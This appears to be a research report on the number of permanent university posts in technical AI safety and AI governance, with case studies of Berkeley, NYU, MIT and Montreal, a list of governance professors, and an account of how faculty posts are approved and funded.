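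Among the other 2015 winners, Conitzer, Russell, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman are each on at least one of the two lists today. Alex Aiken, Peter Asaro, Thomas Dietterich, Stefano Ermon, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso, all professors when they won their grants, are on neither. Rossi went to IBM and Veloso to JPMorgan. Most of the six probably never made AI safety their main subject, so they can't simply go into the 2016 count. But their absence makes it hard to believe that everyone who was in the field then is still in it.

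If one person left for each who stayed, the 2016 count for the nineteen doubles from three to six, and the growth rate drops from 20 to 12 percent a year. If the same share of all 50 of today's safety professors was in place in 2016 (3 out of 19, or 16 percent), that makes about 8, and adding as many who left gives about 16. One departure for every person who stayed is a guess, and probably too high for a period of ten years.

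### McAleese's 21 percent

McAleese estimated that technical AI safety grew by 21 percent a year, measured in FTEs, compared with 12 to 20 percent for professors. His estimate is probably too low, partly because of the founding years in his dataset, so the real gap is probably larger.

He dates the research groups of both Krueger and Steinhardt to 2016, but Krueger had no faculty post until 2021 and Steinhardt had none until 2019. The dataset's other founding years are inconsistent too. Li's is the year she became a professor, while Conitzer's is the year he moved to Carnegie Mellon, 16 years after his first permanent post. A chart of professors based on these dates would place some of them years too early and others years too late.

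The error spreads because McAleese gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding. Krueger's and Steinhardt's groups therefore add 24 FTEs to a 2016 total of about 108, though neither group existed then. The overcount is larger for the companies. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates, from informal information, that Google DeepMind's safety team had three to four FTEs at the end of 2016 and OpenAI's had about one, while McAleese's method gives 30 and 15. The 2025 column below uses the 620 FTEs in his original post. His corrected total of 604 gives the same rounded growth rates.

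| | FTEs in 2016 | FTEs in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's dataset | 108 | 620 | 21% |
| Without the Krueger and Steinhardt groups in 2016 | 84 | 620 | 25% |
| Also with 2016 estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI | 44 | 620 | 34% |

A separate pair of estimates gives a similar growth rate without using founding years. Hilton (2023) estimated in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that there were around 400 people in January 2023. Growth from fewer than 100 in 2017 to 400 is at least 26 percent a year, though the two estimates may not have counted the same kinds of people.

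So the number of professors has probably grown more slowly than the field, and their students and postdocs haven't made up the difference. The 2020 essay includes a guess that about a third of explicit safety work happened at universities. University groups account for 21 percent of the FTEs in McAleese's 2025 dataset, which misses many academics who don't label their work as safety. The Amsterdam student had predicted the opposite, reasoning that most research talent is in universities and most new funders would choose to support academic work.

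## How have Berkeley, NYU, MIT and Mila gained and lost posts?

Berkeley, New York University (NYU), MIT and the Montreal universities that work together through Mila, an AI research institute, have 11 permanent professors who work mainly on AI safety, about a fifth of the strict count of 50. They had two in 2016 and gained the other nine in quite different ways. Four of the 11 are now on leave or have taken a job at an AI company.

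### Berkeley

Berkeley built its group around professors it already employed. On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. Stuart Russell, who leads the centre, had been at Berkeley for thirty years and had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy (2016) described him as more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of.

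Seven other professors joined Russell as co-investigators or collaborators. Three were at Berkeley: Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in computer science, and Tom Griffiths in psychology and cognitive science. Two were at Cornell and two at Michigan. All seven already had professorships, and Open Philanthropy mentioned no plan to create another in its explanation. The hope was that a centre would let people who already worked on safety spend more time on it and give curious researchers a place to learn about it.

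The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre would spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on, so the grant covered more than half of the first year's budget and roughly a sixth of the later one. He had other money, including about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years, but most of it was committed or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, and it knew of no one else likely to give the centre much in the near future. It estimated a 50 percent chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

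CHAI continued after that first grant ended and was still advertising a one-year job in the autumn of 2025. Of its founders, 80,000 Hours lists Griffiths at Princeton, Abbeel is on neither of the two lists of safety professors, and Dragan is on leave.

Dragan was an assistant professor when the centre opened. She is now an associate professor, a rank that normally comes with tenure at the University of California, and she directs AI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, an online database, recorded that she had left Berkeley in 2023. In May 2026 a language model checked the record and flagged it as out of date because its source described her as an associate professor on leave. An automated check is weak evidence that she is on leave, but it fits the two job titles she uses.

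Jacob Steinhardt is the only one of Berkeley's four safety professors who joined the faculty after CHAI opened. He arrived in 2019, and his post is in the statistics department, not at CHAI. Before that he had worked at OpenAI and co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned general worries about AI accidents into a list of research questions. He was still an assistant professor when the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences made him a fellow in 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* now lists him as an associate professor, so Berkeley has almost certainly granted him tenure since then.

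Steinhardt is also the co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit that builds public tools for understanding and debugging AI systems. The project that Schmidt Sciences supported, building AI systems that help people understand other AI systems, is similar to Transluce's work. McAleese estimates that Transluce now has 15 full-time equivalents and the Berkeley group 9. A profile on the website of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, describes Steinhardt as still running the Berkeley group. How he divides his time isn't public, and he could be giving the university anything from a day a week to most of it.

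Dawn Song came to Berkeley in 2007 as a specialist in computer security. Her research has since moved toward the security of AI systems, and Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song* records a senior fellowship for her in 2025. In June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta was hiring her, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, who had together founded Virtue AI, a start-up that sells security tools for AI systems. The article said Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, but did not mention her professorship. It was also not publicly known whether Koyejo would keep teaching at Stanford or take full leave, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese article that draws on reporting by The Information.

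Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the same article that departures had risen sharply in 2026 and that he expected most colleagues who had taken leave to work at AI labs to stay there. He argued that anyone with access to a company's computing power would find it very hard to go back to doing research with graduate students who have hardly any, but he had no figures on how many people return. If he is right about Dragan, and if Song also gives up her post, Berkeley's safety posts will fall from four to two.

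### New York University

NYU gained a safety post in the strict count in 2022, the same year that Sam Bowman, who held it, left for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bowman had joined the university in 2016 to work on how computers process language. His research turned mainly to safety in 2022, when the Alignment Research Group started under him. *Sam Bowman*, a page on the staff-profile site The Org, lists June 2022 as the start of his job at Anthropic. His leave from NYU began that summer.

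At first he worked at both NYU and Anthropic. He wrote in a 2024 NYU profile that he was spending most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic, still advised research at the university and was not accepting new students. An American PhD takes about five years, so a professor who admits nobody after 2022 will have few students left by 2027, even if he never formally closes the group.

Sam Bowman's leave from NYU has no clear end date. The 2024 profile gave its dates as "2022 through at least 2025". In September 2026, NYU Center for Data Science's *Sam Bowman* still listed spring 2025 as the earliest end date. On his website, Bowman calls it a long-term leave and describes himself as "officially" an associate professor. Many American universities limit unpaid leave to a year or two, and his has lasted more than four.

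McAleese's dataset lists the Alignment Research Group as closing in 2024. But in July 2026 NYU (2026) announced that Microsoft had chosen the group for its External Red Team Alliance, which supports outside research on AI safety and security, and named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders. Bowman says he led the group from 2022 to 2024, which matches McAleese's closing date and suggests that NYU named him out of courtesy or habit. NYU is the better authority on whether the group still exists.

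The group seems to have survived because He and Ren had permanent posts of their own. McAleese lists a separate research group, dating from 2021 and with four FTEs, under the name of He, who had been at NYU since 2019. Adding the Alignment Research Group back into McAleese's total would therefore count some people twice. Ren, an assistant professor of computer science and data science, is on neither the Future of Life Institute's list nor the supervisor table.

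A shared name and two colleagues can help a student who is looking for a supervisor, but they don't replace Bowman, who would have admitted students, applied for grants and sat on the committees that choose new professors. Microsoft's announcement came with an unrestricted gift of $25,000, which is less than one research assistant's typical stipend for nine months. Pistorius (2026), writing about a University of Washington lab that received the same sum, counts 18 university groups in the scheme. If all of them got $25,000, Microsoft gave away $450,000, well under half of what CHAI's launch grant provided in a single year.

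He's tenure decision matters more to NYU than any gift. The July announcement listed her as an assistant professor seven years after her appointment, so by the usual timetable a decision should be close or overdue. Universities sometimes extend the timetable, for example for parental leave, and many extended it for everyone during the pandemic. If NYU grants her tenure, it will have a tenured safety professor who works at the university. If it refuses, she will have to leave, and the Alignment Research Group will consist of Ren, whose main subject may not be safety, and Bowman, who works elsewhere.

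### MIT

In 2016, MIT had no professor whose main research was AI safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist there, had helped to start the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and became its president. But his publications were still mainly in cosmology, and his work for the institute was campaigning about AI rather than research on it.

The first safety post went to Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whom MIT hired as an assistant professor in 2021. He had done his PhD at Berkeley, where Russell, who already held a permanent post there, was one of his supervisors. MIT evidently knew it was hiring a safety researcher, since the School of Engineering's notice introducing him, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, gave his research focus as the value alignment problem.

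He runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which McAleese puts at 10 full-time equivalents. The group says it studies how people and AI systems interact, including how a system can learn what people value and what incentives shape its behaviour. It is part of the larger Embodied Intelligence Group in MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. The laboratory will continue whoever works there, but the Algorithmic Alignment Group has one head and, unlike the group at NYU, no second professor among its leaders.

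It is unclear whether Dylan Hadfield-Menell has tenure at MIT. His own website still listed him as an assistant professor in June 2026, but it is probably out of date, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's website listed him as an associate professor in March and Boston University's did in September. At most American universities, including the University of California, promotion to associate professor normally comes with tenure, but MIT promotes people to associate professor first and decides on tenure a few years later. None of the three biographies mentions tenure. He started in 2021, so the decision should come between 2026 and 2028.

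Tegmark is counted from 2022, when he changed research subject. His group at MIT now works on interpretability and has five FTEs in McAleese's dataset. He has had tenure for many years, so his post is as secure as any in the field. He is also president of the Future of Life Institute and was always likely to be on its list, which weakens the evidence for the core nineteen. Only the supervisor table and McAleese's dataset are outside evidence for him.

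Jacob Andreas, the third MIT name in the supervisor table, is listed under interpretability. He studies how computers learn and use language, and in part of his work he studies what a language model represents internally, which is useful for safety. He isn't on the institute's list, and McAleese has no group under his name. He belongs in the broad count. Adding him to the strict count would raise MIT's total from two to three based on one table entry.

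Most of the money for these groups comes from outside the universities, and one philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, has supported four of the 11 professors, at three of the four places. It made Hadfield-Menell an early career fellow in 2022, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, and chose Steinhardt in 2023 and Song in 2025. David Krueger of Montreal is in its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, according to Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger*.

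### Mila and the Montreal universities

Professors from several Montreal universities belong to Mila, a research institute, but their universities employ them and decide on their tenure. David Scott Krueger is a typical example. Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* lists him as a "Core Academic Member" of Mila and an assistant professor in the department of computer science and operations research at the Université de Montréal. The university post is the permanent one. The page also lists affiliations with CHAI at Berkeley and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so adding up the members of research centres would count him three times.

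Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, has been a professor at the Université de Montréal since 1993. He is one of the researchers most responsible for deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. He turned to safety in 2023, when he began to warn publicly that advanced AI could escape human control, so the university gained a safety professor without a new hire.

In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own. Press reports at the time put its initial funding at about $30 million, all from donors, and McAleese estimated that it had 10 full-time-equivalent staff that September. Its researchers' jobs depend on continued donations, but Bengio, like Steinhardt at Berkeley, has a professorship that does not.

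Krueger studied in Montreal from 2013 to 2021, partly under Bengio, and then took his first permanent post at Cambridge. In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of the British government's AI Security Institute. He returned to Montreal as an assistant professor in 2024 and became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair the following year, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. The chair gave him research money for a fixed term but did not create a new job, because CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, awards its chairs to people who already have a university post.

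His move gave Montreal a safety post and took one from Cambridge, so the worldwide total didn't change. McAleese's dataset still lists his group at Cambridge with 15 FTEs, more than it lists for CHAI. A group of that size doesn't usually follow its professor overseas. Students near the end of their PhDs tend to stay and finish, often under another supervisor.

Krueger is also away from Montreal, on leave for 2026, and is not accepting new students. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that wants to stop what it calls the reckless race to build superintelligent AI. When it appealed for donations, Evitable planned to spend the first part of 2026 on media work and polling, then build coalitions with other groups, and then make AI an issue in the American midterm elections. It was self-funded at the time, with about $40,000 tentatively promised by private donors, and hoped for more from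 the Future of Life Institute and two other funders of safety work.

Unlike Bowman and Dragan, he left to campaign, and computing power and company pay had nothing to do with it. According to Evitable's appeal, most current work in AI safety is unlikely to be enough if alignment turns out to be hard, so slowing or stopping AI progress is essential. A professor who believes that has good reason to pause research and campaign. The professorship still helps him, because the appeal lists its founder's credentials among the things that set Evitable apart from similar groups, but Montreal gets no safety research from the post this year.

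Tegan Maharaj is the least certain case of the three. The Future of Life Institute lists her as an assistant professor at "Mila (HEC)", meaning HEC Montréal, the city's French-language business school. She moved there from a similar post at Toronto. She isn't in the supervisor table or McAleese's dataset. Her work also covers ecology and the testing of machine learning systems in realistic settings. She is counted here as mainly a safety researcher, though a stricter judge might leave her out.

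### The posts in 2016, 2021 and 2026

The table gives the number of people at each place who held a permanent post and worked mainly on AI safety. The first two columns give year-end numbers and the third gives numbers for autumn 2026. The last column leaves out Dragan, Song, Bowman and Krueger.

| Place | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 | 2026, without people on leave or at a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
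| NYU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| MIT | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Montreal universities in Mila | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Growth from 2 to 11 is about 19 percent a year, and from 2 to 7 about 13 percent. These four places are prominent partly because they have gained safety professors, so both rates are probably higher than the average university's. Some entries are judgement calls. Song is in the 2021 column because McAleese dates her safety group to 2020, and Berkeley's count that year would be three without her. The 2026 column assumes she has kept her post.

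Berkeley was far ahead in 2021, but neither list names a safety professor it has hired since Steinhardt. Whether it has four posts or two depends on decisions by Dragan and Song, which the university doesn't control. Russell joined the faculty in 1986, so his possible retirement is a further concern for anyone planning ten years ahead. If he retires and his department replaces him with a specialist in another field, CHAI will need a new head, and the obvious internal successor works at Google DeepMind.

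NYU could lose both of its posts through one resignation and one failed tenure review. MIT also has two professors, and Hadfield-Menell's tenure case is still undecided. Montreal's total of three looks more secure, but all three were already professors before they were counted there. Bengio switched to safety research, and the other two moved from Cambridge and Toronto, so two of Montreal's three gains were losses for other universities.

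Of the seven people in the last column, Russell, Steinhardt, Tegmark and Bengio are tenured or almost certainly so, and each has also led a non-profit outside the university. Russell's is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a small body he helped to found. The other three, He, Hadfield-Menell and Maharaj, lead no such organisation, and none of them is known to have tenure yet.

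## Are there permanent posts in AI governance?

None of the 11 professors at Berkeley, NYU, MIT and the Montreal universities works in a law school or a politics department. Other universities employ scholars of AI governance, some of them in permanent posts. A fair guess is about 30 such posts worldwide, but the evidence is much weaker than for the 50 or so technical professors.

### Why these posts are hard to find

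Universities hire by discipline. A law school hires a torts scholar to teach torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. If that person then writes mostly about who should pay when an AI system causes a disaster, the job title is still "professor of law". Politics departments hire specialists in international relations, philosophy departments hire ethicists, and economics departments hire people who study growth or labour. Each department judges tenure by its own field's standards, so young scholars have good reason to publish in that field's journals and describe their work in its terms.

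Most technical safety professors are in computer science or a neighbouring department, so a search of staff pages would find many of them. A search for governance professors would need to cover at least five kinds of department, and their pages often wouldn't contain the word "AI".

On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal website Lawfare, Frazier, Hurwitz and Chilson (2025) discussed how academics could get past the "silos and incentives" that keep them from contributing to AI governance. The speakers' titles illustrate how hard it is to tell who has a permanent post. Kevin Frazier was a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, Gus Hurwitz was a senior fellow and academic director at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, and Neil Chilson worked at a think tank.

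### Three measures of the field

The first measure is the number of Google Scholar profiles labeled "AI governance". McAleese found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, growth of almost 90 percent a year, compared with his 21 percent for technical staff. But anyone with a profile can choose the label, including students and company employees, and scholars of technology policy may have adopted it after ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. The increase is therefore decent evidence of growing interest in AI governance, but poor evidence of jobs.

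The second measure is Hilton's January 2023 estimate of the number of people working directly on existential risk from AI, which combines the results of three methods. People sometimes quote his range of 51 to 359 FTEs for governance and strategy, but that range comes from the first method alone.

| Hilton's method | Technical safety, mean FTEs | Governance and strategy, mean FTEs | Governance and strategy, 90% range |
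|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the organisations in *AI Watch* | 196 | 151 | 51–359 |
| An estimate by Gavin Leech that includes academics, adapted | 580 | 100 | 48–268 |
| McAleese's 2022 estimate, adapted | 267 | 81 | 36–193 |

The geometric mean of the three governance figures is about 107 FTEs. The second row matters most for counting professors, because Hilton adjusted Leech's figures for relevant work in computer science departments and added an estimate for the rest of academia. This produced by far the highest technical figure, but his governance figure fell between the other two. Either few academics worked on the governance of advanced AI at the time, or Hilton underestimated the number in law schools and politics departments. The second explanation is quite possible, because he spent about two days on the exercise and described many of his choices as highly subjective.

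The third measure is McAleese's 2025 dataset, which lists 489 FTEs, not all of them researchers, at 45 organisations outside technical research. The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, accounts for 50, and advocacy groups account for 79. Only four of the organisations are university centres: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, two centres at Cambridge, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Together they have 53 FTEs, or 11 percent of the total, about half the share that university groups have on the technical side.

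Even 53 FTEs is probably too high. Someone at the larger Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on anything relevant to governing highly advanced AI. McAleese replied that his own fractions were guesses and that he could lower the figure. Counting only a quarter of the 25 would reduce the total for the four centres to about 34 FTEs. Like the technical dataset, this one omits professors who work alone in law schools, as many governance scholars do.

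### Fourteen professors

A list of names is a better guide to permanent posts than any of these totals. The table includes people who hold a permanent post, even if they are on leave. Most of their recent research must be about how governments, courts, companies or international bodies should control AI, including the most advanced systems, or how societies should adapt to it. The table excludes people who write mainly about data protection or self-driving cars.

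| Name | University | Department or school | Joined | Main topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Chesterman | National University of Singapore | Law | by 2012 | Regulation of AI and international institutions |
| Virginia Dignum | Umeå, Sweden | Computing science | 2018 | Policy for responsible AI |
| Anton Korinek | Virginia, US | Economics | 2018 | Economic policy for advanced AI |
| Joanna Bryson | Hertie School, Germany | Public policy | 2020 | Accountability and regulation of AI |
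| Philipp Hacker | European University Viadrina, Germany | Law | 2020 | EU law on AI models |
| Baobao Zhang | Syracuse, US | Political science | 2021 | Public opinion and AI policy |
| Jeffrey Ding | George Washington, US | Political science | 2022 | AI and competition between the US and China |
| Peter Salib | Houston, US | Law | 2022 | AI risk and legal rights for AI systems |
| Gabriel Weil | Touro, US | Law | 2022 | Liability for AI disasters |
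| Zhang Linghan | China University of Political Science and Law | Law | by 2023 | Chinese AI legislation |
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins, US | Computer science and public policy | 2024 | Legal institutions for AI |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Carnegie Mellon, US | Philosophy | 2024 | Ethics and risks of advanced AI |
| Noam Kolt | Hebrew University, Israel | Law and computer science | 2024 | Governance of AI agents |
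| Stephen Casper | Harvard, US | Public policy | 2026 | Technical safeguards and AI policy |

The posts and years come from common knowledge and have not been checked against university records, so some years could be wrong by one or two and some people may have moved. Casper was one of the PhD students on the 2021 panel. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, described him as a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, and the table includes him on the assumption that his post is on the tenure track. Chesterman, Dignum, Bryson and Zhang Linghan write about AI in general at least as much as about its most advanced forms. A stricter count would exclude them and leave ten.

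Hadfield and Dignum are probably the only two with AI in their job titles. Hadfield is a professor of "AI alignment and governance", a title that hardly any university had used before.

Eight of the fourteen are in the United States and none is in Britain, though Britain has some of the best-known governance centres. Robert Trager, for instance, co-directs the AI Governance Initiative at the Oxford Martin School, which supports research programmes for limited periods. It is unclear whether his Oxford post is permanent. Someone who reads Chinese or German could almost certainly lengthen the list.

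These professors are newer to permanent posts than the technical ones. Ten of the core nineteen technical professors already had a permanent post at the end of 2016, but only five of these fourteen clearly did: Hadfield, Korinek, Dignum, Bryson and Chesterman. Eight others got their first permanent post in 2020 or later, so hiring has played a larger part here than on the technical side. This doesn't show that universities wanted AI specialists, since a law school, for example, may have needed someone to teach torts.

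Fourteen is a minimum. If one in five of the 300 people with the Google Scholar label has a permanent post and works mainly on advanced AI, the upper limit would be 60. One in five is a guess, and probably too high, because students and consultants can also use the label, though some professors don't use it. About 30 is a reasonable figure between the two. The strict count of 35 to 70 includes hardly any of these people, so adding 30 to its central figure of 50 gives about 80 professors across alignment, robustness and governance.

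A broad count of governance professors would be much larger, because it would include every law or politics professor with a paper on AI. Nobody seems to have attempted such a count.

Professors can account for only a small share of the FTEs in the datasets. If research takes 40 to 60 percent of their time, the thirteen who are not on leave supply between 5 and 8 FTEs. Even 30 professors would supply at most 18 FTEs. Most of the daily work in AI governance happens at non-profits and government bodies.

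### What governance research costs

A technical safety group depends on grants. Six research assistants at the median stipend cost about $164,000 for nine months, excluding computing time. Transformer reported that companies and non-profits, which have more resources than universities and can move faster, increasingly do the work of making AI models safe.

A governance scholar can do a good deal of work with a salary, a library and perhaps one assistant, and legal and philosophical papers often have a single author. Without grants, Weil could still write about liability and Ding could still read Chinese policy documents. Law schools and philosophy departments also tend to judge tenure mainly on publications and teaching, while engineering departments often consider grants too. A few years without grants would therefore do less harm to a young governance scholar's tenure case than to a young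 roboticist's. No survey compares the budgets of governance and engineering groups, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Some governance research is expensive, such as Zhang's opinion surveys. Casper's work on safeguards needs models to test, and economists want data that only the companies have. The centres are much more exposed to a fall in funding than the professors. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, depends on donations. It has 40 full-time-equivalent staff in McAleese's dataset, which is probably more than the combined research time of the world's governance professors. If funding fell, the professors could mostly keep working, but they are a small part of the field.

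### The argument for staying out of the companies

AI companies now hire economists, philosophers and policy scholars as well as engineers. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, a Lawfare essay written with the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, argued that this is dangerous for society. Knowledge of AI is a form of power, they wrote, and a small group of people inside the companies has far more of it than anyone else and uses models months ahead of the public ones. The essay cites OpenAI's figure that, for its median researcher, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Frazier and Chandar call this concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower", and argue that as professors and students leave for it, society risks losing the people who understand AI well enough to govern it.

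Neither of the two is in the table of professors, and Frazier held a fellowship in September 2025. Their decision is evidence of what some governance scholars think, but it can't show how people with permanent posts behave.

Four economists did go to the companies. According to Tiku, Anthropic hired Korinek and Chad Jones in 2026, Google hired Alexander Imas, and OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, is on leave from Duke. The other three are also on leave from their universities, so none of the four posts has formally disappeared. Only Korinek was clearly a governance specialist by the rule used above. Jones is best known for growth theory and Imas for behavioural economics. The loss of specialists is therefore smaller than four famous names might suggest, though one person out of fourteen still matters.

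Governments can also still draw on some of their expertise. Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July 2026, as an independent expert, according to Anthropic. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on workers, expected the new recruits to push their employers to release more data. She was more worried about whether they could speak freely, because few experts both know the technology well and have the public's trust.

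The evidence that technology companies stop former academics from publishing is troubling but thin. Brad Carson, a former university president, said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the firms, so nobody can check the claim, but he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and has no obvious reason to make AI companies look bad. If he is right, companies can do damage by hiring even a few professors, because those professors stop publishing some of what they know.

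Access to data, one of the main attractions of a company job, may also be worth less than it seems. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026, said that records of how people use ChatGPT can't show whether a worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. Watching a company redesign its whole workflow would show that, and an economist outside an AI company might be able to do this as well as one inside.

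Casper wrote in May 2026 that he would never work for a big technology company, after a friend on Capitol Hill told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, a professor who refuses company jobs may have less influence on the laws that the Lawfare essay wants independent experts to help write. Casper also thinks the hiring affects people who never leave, because researchers who hope for a job at Anthropic may avoid certain topics or recommendations. If he is right, the Lawfare argument about departures understates the problem.

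Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) advises universities against trying to keep their scholars by paying them more, partly because the money might come from the same billionaires who back the technology companies. Casper, however, told Tiku that with federal science funding uncertain, he would be open to money from Anthropic or another AI company if it reached him through a third party.

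## How does a university create a safety post, and who pays?

Whoever provides the money for a professorship, the university must also agree to employ someone indefinitely. The department wins approval for the post, advertises it, interviews candidates and makes an offer, which usually takes a year or more. The tenure decision comes about six years later.

### Winning approval during a freeze

A department normally needs a dean's permission to hire, because the salary may stay in the dean's budget for decades. Departments compete for that permission, and a university worried about money can stop granting it.

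Harvard paused faculty and staff hiring in March 2025. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026), an article in the student newspaper, describes how the science departments got new posts anyway. In March 2026 David Johnston, the dean of science, told his department heads that he saw only one chance to bring in new faculty within a year. He had to submit a list of about five posts that shared one intellectual theme and had a clear link to undergraduate teaching. He proposed hiring scientists who apply advanced AI tools to their own subjects. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences authorised 5.5 searches and will pay for them from its own budget.

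A safety theme would have attracted less support. The five searches span at least eight departments, and each can use a scientist who is good with AI, but an alignment specialist fits only in computer science and perhaps statistics. A dean who needs many departments to back a proposal therefore has little reason to build it around safety. Nothing suggests that anyone at Harvard proposed a safety theme and was turned down.

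Some faculty disliked the winning theme. Avi Loeb, an astronomer, argued that Harvard should wait a few years, because it is difficult to base long-term appointments on a fast-changing technology. That objection would apply to safety too, since a specialist in the failures of today's chatbots may hold the post until the 2050s. But it also applies to most computer scientists, and departments hire them expecting them to learn new things.

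### The advertisement and the committee

The wording of an advertisement affects who applies, but a department that lists AI safety can still hire in another field. Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), advertised a post starting in September 2026 under the title *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society*. The first of its five areas of interest was "AI Safety & Trustworthiness", which covered attacks on AI systems, bot detection and secure AI. The other four included misinformation, online hate and bias, so Binghamton could fill the post with a misinformation specialist.

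Faculty searches can also use terms that sound like AI safety but mean something else. Harvard's two statistics searches mention "trustworthy AI-enabled discovery", which is mainly about whether scientists can rely on results they obtained with AI. A safety researcher could apply, but would have to present their work as a contribution to statistics.

Binghamton asked for a CV, three references, and statements on research, teaching and diversity. The cover letter had to name the applicant's main teaching and research areas in one sentence, so a safety researcher had to decide whether to write "AI safety" or "machine learning". Binghamton also warned in the advertisement that sponsorship for an H-1B, the usual work visa for foreign professors in the United States, might not be available.

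A committee of professors then reads the applications. Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) had received more than 500 for a programme of just over 30 posts, and was still receiving more. The 11 reviewers it named come from seven schools, including law, public health and design, and only two are engineers. One of these, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, co-wrote a book on attacks against machine learning and is well able to judge a paper on robustness. Most of the others would have to rely on the reputation of the journal or conference, the number of citations and the referees' opinions.

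Safety researchers who publish at the large machine learning conferences do well with hiring committees, which already know those conferences. Those who publish mainly on forums or as preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review, are at a disadvantage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is itself a preprint, but Steinhardt, who co-wrote it, also had many conference papers when Berkeley hired him. Careers like his show that candidates can succeed with a conventional publication record that includes safety work. Nobody seems to have studied the candidates who were turned down.

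Departments usually invite a handful of candidates for a day or two of interviews and a public talk, and then the professors vote. They tend to favour candidates whom several of them can imagine working with. A department with no safety researcher has nobody to make that case for a safety candidate, which is one reason a first safety hire is harder than a second.

### The offer and the tenure review

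An offer includes a salary, a teaching load and start-up money, a one-off sum that pays for students, equipment and computing until the new professor wins grants. Two research assistants for three years would cost about $164,000 at the median stipend, before tuition and computing. Experiments on large AI models can add a lot to that. An outside funder can help with start-up costs without paying anyone's salary. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, a 2025 call for proposals with about $40 million available, let applicants ask for "academic start-up packages". A candidate who may bring such a grant is cheaper to hire.

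Senior candidates can skip the probationary years, but they need a university record. One advertisement for an AI professor on AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, required at least six years of university-level experience for the senior ranks, and a record of teaching, research and service that would justify tenure. A researcher who had spent ten years at an AI company would probably fall short on teaching and service, however good their research. Most people with the right record are already professors elsewhere. A university that hires one of them gains a safety post, but the total number of safety posts rises only if the old university hires another safety researcher.

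For the tenure review, the department asks senior professors at other universities, normally not former supervisors or close collaborators, to assess the candidate's work. The world has about 50 technical safety professors, many without tenure, so there may not be enough suitable specialists. The department can ask other machine learning professors instead, which is fine if the candidate's papers matter to machine learning generally but riskier if they matter mainly to people worried about advanced AI.

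### The price of a post

Donors can pay for a post through an endowment. The university invests the gift and spends a small part each year, commonly 4 to 5 percent at American universities, so that the income lasts indefinitely. The best-known recent example is the University of Chicago, which received $50 million from Rika and Joe Mansueto and hopes to raise nearly $200 million in all to recruit, retain and support 20 scholars, or about $10 million each. Some of the money may go to wider research and teaching, so the posts alone probably cost a little less.

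Other gifts suggest $10 million is a normal amount for a prominent professor's chair. The Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA* announced a chair "funded at the $10 million level" for David Danks at the University of Virginia. Harvard has asked donors for the same amount per professorship. Georgetown received more, according to The Hoya's *A $13.7 million gift creates endowed chair in computer science*, while the University of Arizona set up a computing chair with much less.

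| Endowment | Amount | Yearly income at 4 to 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona chair | $2 million | $80,000–$100,000 |
| Virginia chair, or one Chicago scholar | $10 million | $400,000–$500,000 |
| Georgetown chair | $13.7 million | about $550,000–$685,000 |

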